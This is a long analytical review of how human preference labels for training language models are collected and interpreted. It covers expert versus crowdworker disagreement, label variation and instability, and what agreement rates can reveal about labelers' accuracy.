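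Experts can mislabel a sentence because they know the subject. Annotators in one task had to label what each sentence expressed. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. Experts marked it as saying that hemophilia causes the disease, because they knew that it does. Crowdworkers read it more literally and correctly marked no relation.

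Aroyo and Welty are also wary of detailed instructions. Under the guidelines for a 2002 project, labelers had to assume that geographic relations never change. They therefore had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital based on a sentence saying that she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". A rule like this raises agreement by making people give an answer they may not believe.

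Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation between labels. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. In one of her examples, somebody asks if everything is OK and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which reasonable people can take as a yes or a no. She accepts that a single correct label makes sense for questions like the capital of Italy, and that some differences between labels are errors, such as those caused by a lapse of attention.

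The definition depends on the word "plausible", and Plank admits that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem. She advises publishing every labeler's answer, with information about the labelers and how they worked, so that others can study the differences. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and still criticize the habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

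### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne defends variation, and his three roles for labelers (extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence and deciding with authority) imply different ways of treating it. When labelers have authority, their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such labelers to a "mini-legislature".

An individual labeler has no such authority merely because a company hired her. In Coyne's view, the labelers as a group must be randomly selected from the public or representative of it, and the designers must agree to be guided by them. The small teams that labeled OpenAI's and Anthropic's early datasets would not qualify.

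Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Labelers' role | Whom to select | Sample question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to choose as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels, or agreement among labelers | One answer per item |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement among labelers | One answer per item |
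| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share choosing each answer |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

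Designers' own labels are a suitable answer key only in the first row, where the labeler is predicting what the designer would have chosen and the designer can overrule the label. When labels are evidence about a fact, the labeler may know something the designer doesn't, so a designer who marks every differing label as wrong discards evidence that could have corrected her. When labels are evidence about a community, scoring them against the designer's measures only how closely the community resembles her. Labelers who lose their jobs for disagreeing with the designers can't exercise authority over them.

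Coyne's objection applies to answer keys written by designers. It does not rule out checking crowdworkers' medical labels against physicians' labels, because he advises preferring people with expertise on factual questions. The case for domain experts therefore still holds within the second row, although physicians' labels are only evidence and can be wrong.

He also allows an exception for designers who only want the labels to be true. They are still extending their own judgement in a sense, but they should choose labelers for their knowledge rather than because they think like the designers.

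Some of the roles can be combined. People accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors weighed the evidence and partly because of how they were chosen, so labels can serve as both evidence and authority. Extension can't be combined with authority, because selecting labelers who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

Developers can also mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's labelers had to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that the instruction leaves open whose idea of harm they should apply. One labeler may guess at company policy, another may follow her own conscience, and a third may consider what her neighbors would think. He suggests this confusion may partly explain the low agreement rates in published work. If so, two labelers with identical values could disagree because they understood the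 job differently.

### One response, three questions

Suppose someone asks an assistant what a line in a rap song means and when the song came out. The response explains the line and gives a year. It is full of exclamation marks, and it quotes the line in full, including a slur.

The year is a question of fact, so if two labelers disagree about it, at least one is wrong, and a single labeler who looks it up provides better evidence than ten who guess.

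The exclamation marks are a matter of house style, which Coyne would usually leave to the designers because a company is entitled to choose the tone its product uses with customers. Labelers may know more about what customers like, however. A labeler who likes the exclamation marks has made no mistake about the response, but if the company wants a neutral tone and hired her to apply its policy, her label is wrong for that purpose.

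In Coyne's view, whether the quotation is offensive depends on a community's standards. If 30% of a representative sample find it offensive, the label should be 30%. A majority vote would reduce that figure to "not offensive", and neither a designer nor a professor of linguistics could correct the figure by disagreeing with it. How the model should act when 30% of people are offended is a separate question, which representatives may need to decide. Coyne reserves decisions by representatives for matters such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy.

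A preference label combines all these judgements into one choice. Suppose a second response is neutral in tone and replaces the slur with asterisks, but gives the wrong year. A music historian might choose the first response for its accuracy, and a crowdworker might choose the second because it masks the slur. An answer key based on the historian's choices would mark the crowdworker wrong, even if she had noticed the wrong year and decided the slur was worse.

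Coyne proposes splitting the label into separate questions about accuracy, style and offensiveness, each with its own labelers, instructions and checks. Some dimensions need splitting further. He cites research that divides helpfulness into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a physician could reasonably be the standard for correctness but not verbosity.

The proposal costs more, and it leaves the developer to decide how to weigh a wrong year against a slur. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle the weighting. The proposal prevents a labeler's personal trade-off from being mistaken for a judgement about accuracy, though it doesn't provide the weights.

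### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Everything so far assumes that labelers prefer the responses they choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the case for respecting both sides of a disagreement is weaker. The paper draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues people gave nearly random answers when asked the same question months apart.

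Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses to labeling tasks into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view. A constructed preference is one the labeler forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, as when a labeler misreads the scale. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may still be weak.

To tell them apart, the researchers propose checking whether a person gives the same answer when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded, and when its two responses appear in reverse order. They also suggest comparing answers to different items that involve the same value.

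They applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs (20%). This figure overstates the problem, because labelers are supposed to score different responses differently, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same response.

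The researchers then studied the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

| Type of response | Cases out of 44 |
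|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 |

The repeated scores are good evidence that some labels are unstable, but the classification is more speculative. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the types partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they were likely to class greetings and similar remarks as non-attitudes, as they did in all 18 such cases. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so their results can't show how common each type is.

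In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

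Not all the pairs are clearly equivalent. In one, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would look for an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the second asks for detailed steps and omits that assurance. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers treat an explicit safety purpose as a good reason to rate a prompt as less harmful, so someone who rated the second prompt as more harmful was being consistent.

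### What the 18.6% measures

In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, removing the less consistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But this analysis defines inconsistency differently, without using repeated or reworded items.

The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated how widely the person's ratings varied. They divided this by the variation expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random:

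inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, but it could also mean that the person pays little attention to differences between the prompts. For example, prompts about cruelty to animals might range from children teasing a cat to graphic torture. Someone who rates the teasing at 20 and the torture at 95 will have a higher variance for the theme than someone who rates every prompt at 90, even if the first person would give the same ratings next month.

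People with low ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than people with high ratios. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness. It may equally show that people who distinguish mild from severe cases rate the mild ones lower.

To simulate a small labeling project, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. That figure implies about 91 prompts if it includes only the 17, or about 150 if it includes both counts. The researchers also did not test a randomly chosen half, which would probably have changed some close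 votes too.

The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of labelers can matter a great deal for borderline prompts. But the excluded people may still have had real preferences, and a developer who filtered them out might remove the variation that Plank wants to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

Both datasets use ratings, but people may be more consistent when they choose between two responses. Someone who rates a response at 63 one day and 85 the next might prefer it to the alternative on both days. The researchers expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. Stability is less certain when the responses are close in quality, which is also when experts and crowdworkers are most likely to have different but acceptable preferences.

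### The same pairs in two formats

If either choice is acceptable for some pairs of responses, people should disagree about those pairs however the question is asked. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this on 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

Thirty-three computer science graduate students labeled the pairs of responses, with two students assigned to each pair. In one task, they rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response or neither, and said whether the chosen response was a little or much better. The same students did both tasks on the same pairs at different times. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

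In the comparison task, two students gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. When the researchers worked out preferences from the separate ratings, the figures were 54% and 0.38. Comparing responses therefore produced little or no more agreement than rating them.

A student's own answers also changed with the format. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, although the kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.50. A student's choice in one format was thus about as likely to match another student's choice as to match her own in the other.

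Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points. About 10% of the separate ratings and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous, but the ambiguous items were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. The researchers conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the item.

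This counts against treating every split between labelers as a property of the responses. However, two unrelated sets of roughly these sizes would have an overlap of a little over 0.1, so more pairs divided labelers in both formats than chance would explain. With only two labelers per pair, the test can also miss pairs that divide people. Even when readers are evenly split, two labelers will agree half the time.

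The threshold also excludes mild disagreements. In the comparison task, the students chose opposite responses for 19% of the pairs. About a third of these did not count as ambiguous, because both students called their choice only a little better. In those pairs, both responses could plausibly be acceptable.

The students also never did the same task twice, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the format and how much from students who would have changed their minds anyway.

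### When a disagreement counts as a second acceptable view

An exchange that Dsouza and Kovatchev print from the dataset shows why developers need to look at the reasons behind a label. A user insists on stealing a car and says he doesn't care that it is illegal. One response warns him again and suggests Uber or Lyft. The other tells him that the law exists for a reason. Both refuse to help, and a labeler could reasonably prefer either the practical suggestion or the moral point.

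In the other example, a user asks whether three shrimp would be fine for someone with a shellfish allergy. The response advises against it but adds that serious consequences are very unlikely. A labeler who rates this highly because it sounds careful has missed a dangerous claim, since even a small amount of shellfish can cause a severe reaction in some people. Her rating is a mistake even if many other labelers agree with it.

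A disagreement should therefore count as one of judgement only if it remains once both labelers know the same facts. The developer can show each labeler what the other noticed and ask both to choose again. Many disagreements will probably disappear at this point, as most did when OpenAI's summarization researchers discussed theirs.

Each labeler should also judge some pairs again later, with the responses in the opposite order. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would identify people who are guessing or wavering, but not people who understand the question differently. Two labelers would both pass if one always took "helpful" to mean informative and the other always took it to mean comforting. Asking labelers to explain each choice in a sentence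 would help reveal the difference, and the developer could then decide whether to clarify the instructions or keep both meanings.

Agreement from other labelers is evidence for a label, but it doesn't prove the label right. After setting aside the least clear sentences, Aroyo and Welty treat a worker as unreliable if she regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. This protects a minority whose members agree with one another. But a minority can share a mistake, and a worker who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who checked the answer.

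A preference that passes these tests is real and informed, but whether it should affect the label depends on the labeler's role. A company that wants a neutral tone can overrule a labeler who sincerely likes exclamation marks, but it has no right to overrule her answers if it hired her as part of a representative sample to report what people find offensive.

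## What agreement rates can show about correctness

Repeated labels, written reasons and discussion help separate mistakes from differences of judgement, but most studies of preference data publish only an agreement rate. To infer correctness from that rate, a developer has to assume something about how people choose, and different assumptions lead to very different conclusions.

### A model with one right answer

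Suppose one response in every pair is truly better, and each person finds it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

which rearranges to

(2p − 1)² = 2A − 1

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, labelers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. That makes (2p − 1)² equal to 0.44, so p is about 0.83. Under these assumptions, a seemingly mediocre agreement rate comes from labelers who are right about five times out of six. OpenAI published only the agreement rates, and the accuracies calculated from them here hold only if the assumptions do.

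In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed a version of this model for anthropologists, who often get conflicting answers from the people they interview and have no answer key. In it, a person knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses. With two options, a labeler who is right with probability p has D = 2p − 1, so one who is right 83% of the time knows the answer to 66% of the pairs and guesses half of the rest correctly.

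Two people match more often than chance only on pairs where both know the answer. For people with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the rule is

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The left side is kappa, with chance agreement set at one half. A kappa of 0.46 is therefore consistent with two people who each know the answer to 68% of the pairs, since 0.68 × 0.68 is about 0.46.

Romney and colleagues assume that everyone answers with respect to the same truth, that they answer independently, and that all questions are equally difficult. The last assumption probably doesn't hold for preference labels. Suppose everyone gets the same 44% of pairs right and tosses a coin on the other 56%. Two labelers will again agree 72% of the time, but each is right on only 72% of the pairs. If difficulty varies and people still answer each pair independently, a 72% agreement rate means average accuracy is at most 83%. Shared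 mistakes make the true figure lower still, because they raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

### Researchers against labelers

In their main comparison, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time and that labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time. In the model, the first rate implies that researchers are correct 84% of the time. Given that accuracy, the second rate implies that labelers are correct 90% of the time.

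Sampling error in the researchers' rate is large enough to reverse this order. The table holds the labeler–researcher rate at 77%.

| Agreement between two researchers | Researchers' accuracy | Labelers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 69% (one standard error lower) | 81% | 94% |
| 73% (as reported) | 84% | 90% |
| 77% (one standard error higher) | 87% | 87% |
| 81% (two standard errors higher) | 89% | 84% |

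In the training data, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time and with researchers 73% of the time. These rates give estimated accuracies of 83% for labelers and 85% for researchers, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The figures don't establish which group is more accurate.

Agreement rates show why agreement with a researcher is a poor measure of accuracy. If researchers are right 84% of the time, a labeler who never made a mistake would agree with them on only 84% of the pairs, and the researchers would record the other 16% as her errors. Groups of at least three labelers reached 84% agreement with researchers on these comparisons. If that estimate of researchers' accuracy is right, the groups had little room left to improve on this measure, however good their judgement was.

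### The same rate without a right answer

Suppose instead that no response is better than any other. People have different tastes, and on every pair 83% of them prefer one response and 17% prefer the other. Two random people agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time. This is the same calculation as before, with "in the majority" in place of "right".

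Pooling labels doesn't show whether disagreement comes from labeler error or from differing tastes. If each labeler is right 83% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 92% of the time. That vote should agree with a researcher who is also right 83% of the time on 78% of pairs (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). This is close to what Stiennon and colleagues observed, which was a rise in agreement from 72% to 77% with pooling. But differing tastes lead to the same prediction. If 83% of people prefer the more popular response in each pair, three random people vote for it 92% of the time and a random researcher prefers it 83% of the time, so the expected agreement is again 78%.

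The improvement counts against the coin-tossing example, in which a vote of three labelers would match a researcher no more often than one labeler does. It suggests that most people favor the same response on many of the pairs where labelers disagree. They could favor it because it is better or because it is more popular.

Ziegler and colleagues were wary of treating disagreement as noise, warning that averaging more labels would not resolve all the practical difficulties of an ambiguous task. If disagreement is modeled as noise, averaging recovers whatever most people would choose, whether or not that choice is correct.

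Indifference can also produce the same figures. If 66% of people prefer the first response and the other 34% have no preference but must choose, half of the indifferent group will pick the first response, and the split is again 83 to 17. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. When nobody records who gave which label and everyone must choose one of two responses, the labels show what share of people chose each response, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people had no clear preference.

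Saravanan and colleagues show that two kinds of extra data settle these questions. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no clear preference, and asking the same person again reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. In the example, labelers who make random slips would match their earlier choices only 72% of the time, while labelers with fixed tastes would match them every time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data generated to fit the theory, so their performance on real labelers, who may remember their first answer, is still unknown.

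However, giving a labeler the same comparison twice can't distinguish taste from lasting ignorance. A labeler who doesn't know the Python bug that skips list items will miss it on Monday and again on Friday, and make the same wrong choice both times.

Agreement rates are easier to interpret when we also know how consistently each person answers. Romney and colleagues describe a study by Boster, who walked Aguaruna people through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them to name the variety of each plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. We would expect this if the people who disagreed were unsure of the names. A minority with its own settled names would have been as consistent as everyone else.

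### What a rate rules out

A 72% agreement rate between two people limits what their average error rate can be, even without any assumption about independence or difficulty. If every pair has exactly one better response, then exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagree on 28% of the pairs, so their average error rate must be at least 14%. It could be as high as 86% if they were also wrong every time they agreed.

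Agreement rates are therefore better evidence of errors than of correct labels. If there is a right answer, a low rate means that at least some labelers are often wrong, but a high rate shows only that they are responding to the same thing, which may not be correctness. In the model, 72% agreement fits an accuracy p of either 0.83 or 0.17, and the lower value describes labelers who choose a polished falsehood about five times out of six.

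Agreement can also stay the same when all the labelers change their standard. Stiennon and colleagues worried about such "labeler drift", in which labelers' criteria gradually shift as they gain experience or new people join. To guard against it, they included comparisons between the baseline model's summary and the poster's own in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. These rates stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a shift even if all the labelers make it together.

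### A different target in 2019

Agreement rates are more informative when researchers measure them both within and between two groups. If both groups are trying to find the same right answer, the rates within each group predict how often members of different groups should agree. Agreement below that prediction suggests that the groups are using different criteria.

The 2019 experiment provides all three rates for the same tasks. Its labelers chose the best of four responses, so the formula changes. Suppose a person who misses the best response is equally likely to pick any of the other three. Then

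A = 1/4 + (3/4) × q₁ × q₂, where q = (4p − 1)/3

As before, q is the probability that a person knows the answer. On the sentiment task, where people chose the happiest continuation of a story, two labelers agreed 38% of the time, which gives a q of 0.42. Two authors agreed 62% of the time, which gives a q of 0.70. An author and a labeler should therefore agree on 47% of the items (1/4 + (3/4) × 0.42 × 0.70).

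| Who agreed | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Author and labeler, predicted for a shared target | 47% | 52% |
| Author and labeler, observed | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |

The prediction for sentiment is within the margin of error. The labelers seem to have looked for the same thing as the authors but found it less often. More labels per item would have helped, because the labelers' errors were largely independent of one another.

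On the summaries, the observed rate is 14 points below the prediction, about two and a half times the combined standard error. Labelers agreed with one another more often on the summaries than on sentiment, but they agreed with the authors less often. Carelessness can't explain this, since careless labelers would also disagree with one another. The labelers appear to have shared a standard that differed from the authors' standard.

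This conclusion relies on the table that Ziegler and colleagues printed, which conflicts with their main text. If the text is right and the table's two rows are swapped, the shortfall is in the sentiment task instead, with a predicted rate of 52% and an observed rate of 38%. The predicted rate for summaries is then 47%, close to the observed 46%. The labelers' preference for copied sentences makes the table more plausible, although few responses in this sample contained any.

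The two groups may also disagree because they find different posts difficult. If labelers did well on posts about relationships and authors did well on posts about computers, the members of each group could agree fairly well among themselves but poorly with the other group, even if everyone had the same idea of a good summary. The calculation shows that random slips do not explain the disagreement between the groups, but it does not show what does explain it or which group was right.

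The 2020 study doesn't report all three agreement rates for the same comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the baseline comparisons, and labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. Combining these rates gives a predicted agreement between the groups of 72 or 73%, which is what OpenAI found. There is therefore no sign that the two groups applied different standards. We might expect this, since OpenAI trained and screened the labelers.

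### Estimating errors without an answer key

With three or more labelers, the same reasoning gives an estimate of each person's accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of two-way choices, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. Their kappas are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and each should be the product of the two labelers' D values. Multiplying the two kappas that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her D, which is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Her D is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla.

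*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general method for estimating observers' error rates when the true answers are unknown. The paper deals with patients' records, which contain errors but can't be checked against true answers. The method works with more than two options and estimates a separate set of error rates for each observer. It can show, for instance, that one doctor tends to record moderate pain as severe while another does the opposite.

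Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, describes two alternating steps. The program first estimates how likely each possible answer is to be true, given everyone's labels and their current error rates. If Ana prefers the left-hand response while Ben and Carla prefer the right, the odds are 9 to 6 in Ana's favor, so the left-hand response has a 60% chance of being better. (Ana's odds of being right are 9 to 1. Ben's are 4 to 1 and Carla's 1.5 to 1, and together they make 6 to 1.)

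The program then uses these probabilities to update the error rates. On this pair, it counts Ana as 60% right and Ben and Carla as 40% right. It repeats both steps, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Snow and colleagues needed some expert labels to decide how much weight to give each crowdworker, but this method finds the weights from the crowdworkers' labels alone.

The weights are reliable only if agreement comes from knowledge. Ana, Ben and Carla would have the same agreement rates if their accuracies were 10%, 20% and 40%. The usual way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that people are right more often than not. That assumption is false for the Python functions, where most labelers would choose the broken one. The method would treat the broken function as correct and the few programmers who spotted the bug as unreliable.

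Lasting differences in taste can also make the method overconfident. Suppose 60% of labelers always choose the shorter response and 40% always choose the longer one. The method would classify the shorter responses as correct and the minority as always wrong. Because a labeler who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, it would count every vote for the longer response as further evidence for the shorter one, and would give the shorter response a probability close to 1 despite the 60–40 split.

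Romney and colleagues avoid this by not allowing a negative D. In their model, everyone should agree with everyone else at least as often as chance predicts. If some people reliably agree less often than that, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model does not apply, perhaps because those people do not share the same knowledge. A developer can run this check before estimating anyone's accuracy, and it would reveal the two camps above but not a mistake that everyone shares.

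Shared belief was less of a problem for anthropologists because it came close to determining the correct answer. When Boster asked the Aguaruna what kind of manioc was growing in a garden, the correct name was whatever they called it. The same holds for a preference label that records what users like, but not for one that depends on whether two drugs interact, because labelers can agree about that and be wrong.

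The method also needs several labels per item, and OpenAI usually collected only one. OpenAI could have used its shared pool of questions to estimate each labeler's accuracy, but those estimates could not have shown which labels were wrong on items with a single label.

### Agreement after discussion

OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Under the model, that rate would imply 97% accuracy if they had answered independently. But discussion can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

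Suppose two researchers are each right 84% of the time. They are both right on 70% of the pairs, both wrong on 3%, and disagree on the other 27%. If they discuss each disagreement until they settle on one answer, they end up agreeing on every pair, but the accuracy of their joint answers depends on who prevails. If the one who was right always persuades the other, the joint answers are right 97% of the time. If the more stubborn one always prevails, the joint answers are right 84% of the time, no better than either researcher's own.

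Comparing the joint answers of two pairs of researchers could distinguish these cases. The pairs would agree 95% of the time if they had corrected their mistakes, but only 73% of the time if one researcher in each pair had merely given way to the other. OpenAI reported no such comparison.

In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia et al., 2023), six pairs of researchers, all co-authors, rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. They started from deliberately brief definitions, and each pair worked out its own rules without consulting the other pairs.

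Two of the pairs rated 50 replies separately, discussed their differences for half an hour, and rated the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to new replies. Their agreement fell at first but recovered more quickly than before. The other four pairs got new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. People may therefore agree much more on items they have already discussed than on new ones, which is a reason to be careful with the 95% figure.

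Agreement between the two pairs that reached the threshold was lower than agreement within each pair. One pair judged a reply's information content by how specific it was, and the other by its length and correctness. Pairs also disagreed about humanlikeness. Two ignored the conversation leading up to a reply, so a chatbot that repeated the other speaker word for word could score highly. Two others gave such a reply a low score.

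Both rules are reasonable readings of a vague definition, and a pair of annotators who consistently follow either one will have high agreement. Lee and colleagues compare the rules to common law, in which each country builds on its own precedents. A researcher who saw only one pair's kappa could not tell that another pair had settled on different rules.

Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to Mechanical Turk workers. The table shows the workers' kappas.

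| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using pair 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using pair 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for pairs 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for pairs 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Changing the guidelines made little difference to judgments of appropriateness among the last four pairs, and researchers in different pairs had also agreed fairly well about it. All six pairs had asked whether the reply made sense in context. Agreement between people who never spoke is better evidence that they were judging the same thing than agreement reached after a meeting, although they could still share a mistake.

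The workers had passed a screening test that required an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers. But on the larger task, workers following the same guidelines sometimes barely agreed. The 75% target in InstructGPT's screening test is similarly weak evidence about the labels that successful candidates later produced.

### Reliable workers and the experts' answers

Screening workers can produce agreement and still leave it unclear whether their labels are correct. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for dependable Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries. They began with 200 people in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%.

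In a qualifying task, workers judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. The researchers compared the workers' answers with their own and kept those who made at most one mistake. Sixty-two people failed an attention check that told them to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 26 qualified. Those who continued were asked to score 40 more summaries, which took about an hour, and 12 finished. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

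Eight of the 12 then completed the main test. They compared short summaries of the same news story and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.534 among the selected workers, 0.080 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection, and 0.513 among eight workers recruited through CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted participants.

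To check correctness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 of the questions and compared the workers' median answers with those of experts. The correlation was 0.03 for the selected workers and 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers. The experts' alpha was 0.52, so two groups with nearly identical reliability gave answers that seemed almost unrelated.

The confidence interval for the selected workers runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which the researchers consider too wide to support any conclusion about how well workers match experts. The workers' true agreement with the experts may be much higher than the estimate of 0.03. The researchers conclude that their procedure does not guarantee correct answers and recommend adding a separate test of correctness.

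At least one of the 50 questions has a clear answer. In that question, one summary said that it is rare to have a chief executive who doesn't speak to the press or often appear in public. The other read, in full, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Workers rated how much of the second summary's information appeared in the first, which mentions neither China nor entrepreneurs. The experts gave it 1, the lowest score. The median answer was 5 among both the selected workers and the CloudResearch workers, whom the researchers had recruited separately.

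## Whether experts agree with one another more than crowdworkers do

In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts agreed with one another about as well as the selected crowdworkers did. This weakens the case for using experts as the reference standard. If experts notice problems that crowdworkers miss, such as a bug or a wrong dose, two experts working separately should agree more often than two crowdworkers on the same items.

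### What convergence would show

Under the model with one right answer, suppose each expert knows the better response in 80% of pairs, each crowdworker knows it in 40%, and both guess at random on the rest. Two experts will then agree on 82% of pairs and two crowdworkers on 58%.

A shared mistake would produce the same 82% agreement, and experts are prone to shared mistakes because they have similar training. If physicians' textbooks contain an outdated warning, physicians who have never met will all mark down a response that omits it.

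### Experts and crowdworkers on empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, present a case that favors experts. They studied 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Each dataset had its own rating questions, 21 in all, such as whether the helper explores the other person's experiences and how far the helper dismisses their emotions.

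Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They worked separately and used the same questions and scales as the crowdworkers. Between one and eleven crowdworkers rated each conversation.

Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Between the crowd's average rating and the median expert's rating, the median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results fits 0.33.)

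The 0.33 measures how well crowdworkers matched experts, so it doesn't show whether experts agree with one another more than crowdworkers do. Crowdworkers' average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, so part of the mismatch may come from crowdworkers sharing a more generous standard.

Crowdworkers sometimes read the same message in opposite ways. One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it showed understanding, and a fourth that it encouraged the person to say more.

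In one of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations where the median expert found the response dismissive. No two experts ever disagreed in this way.

The contrast between experts and crowdworkers is smaller than it looks. If the median of three experts is "dismissive", at least two of them said so, and only one could have disagreed. A typical conversation had three crowdworkers. If each had a 20% chance of seeing validation or understanding, there was a 49% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.8³). The finding is therefore consistent with about one crowdworker in five misreading the conversation, if it is a misreading.

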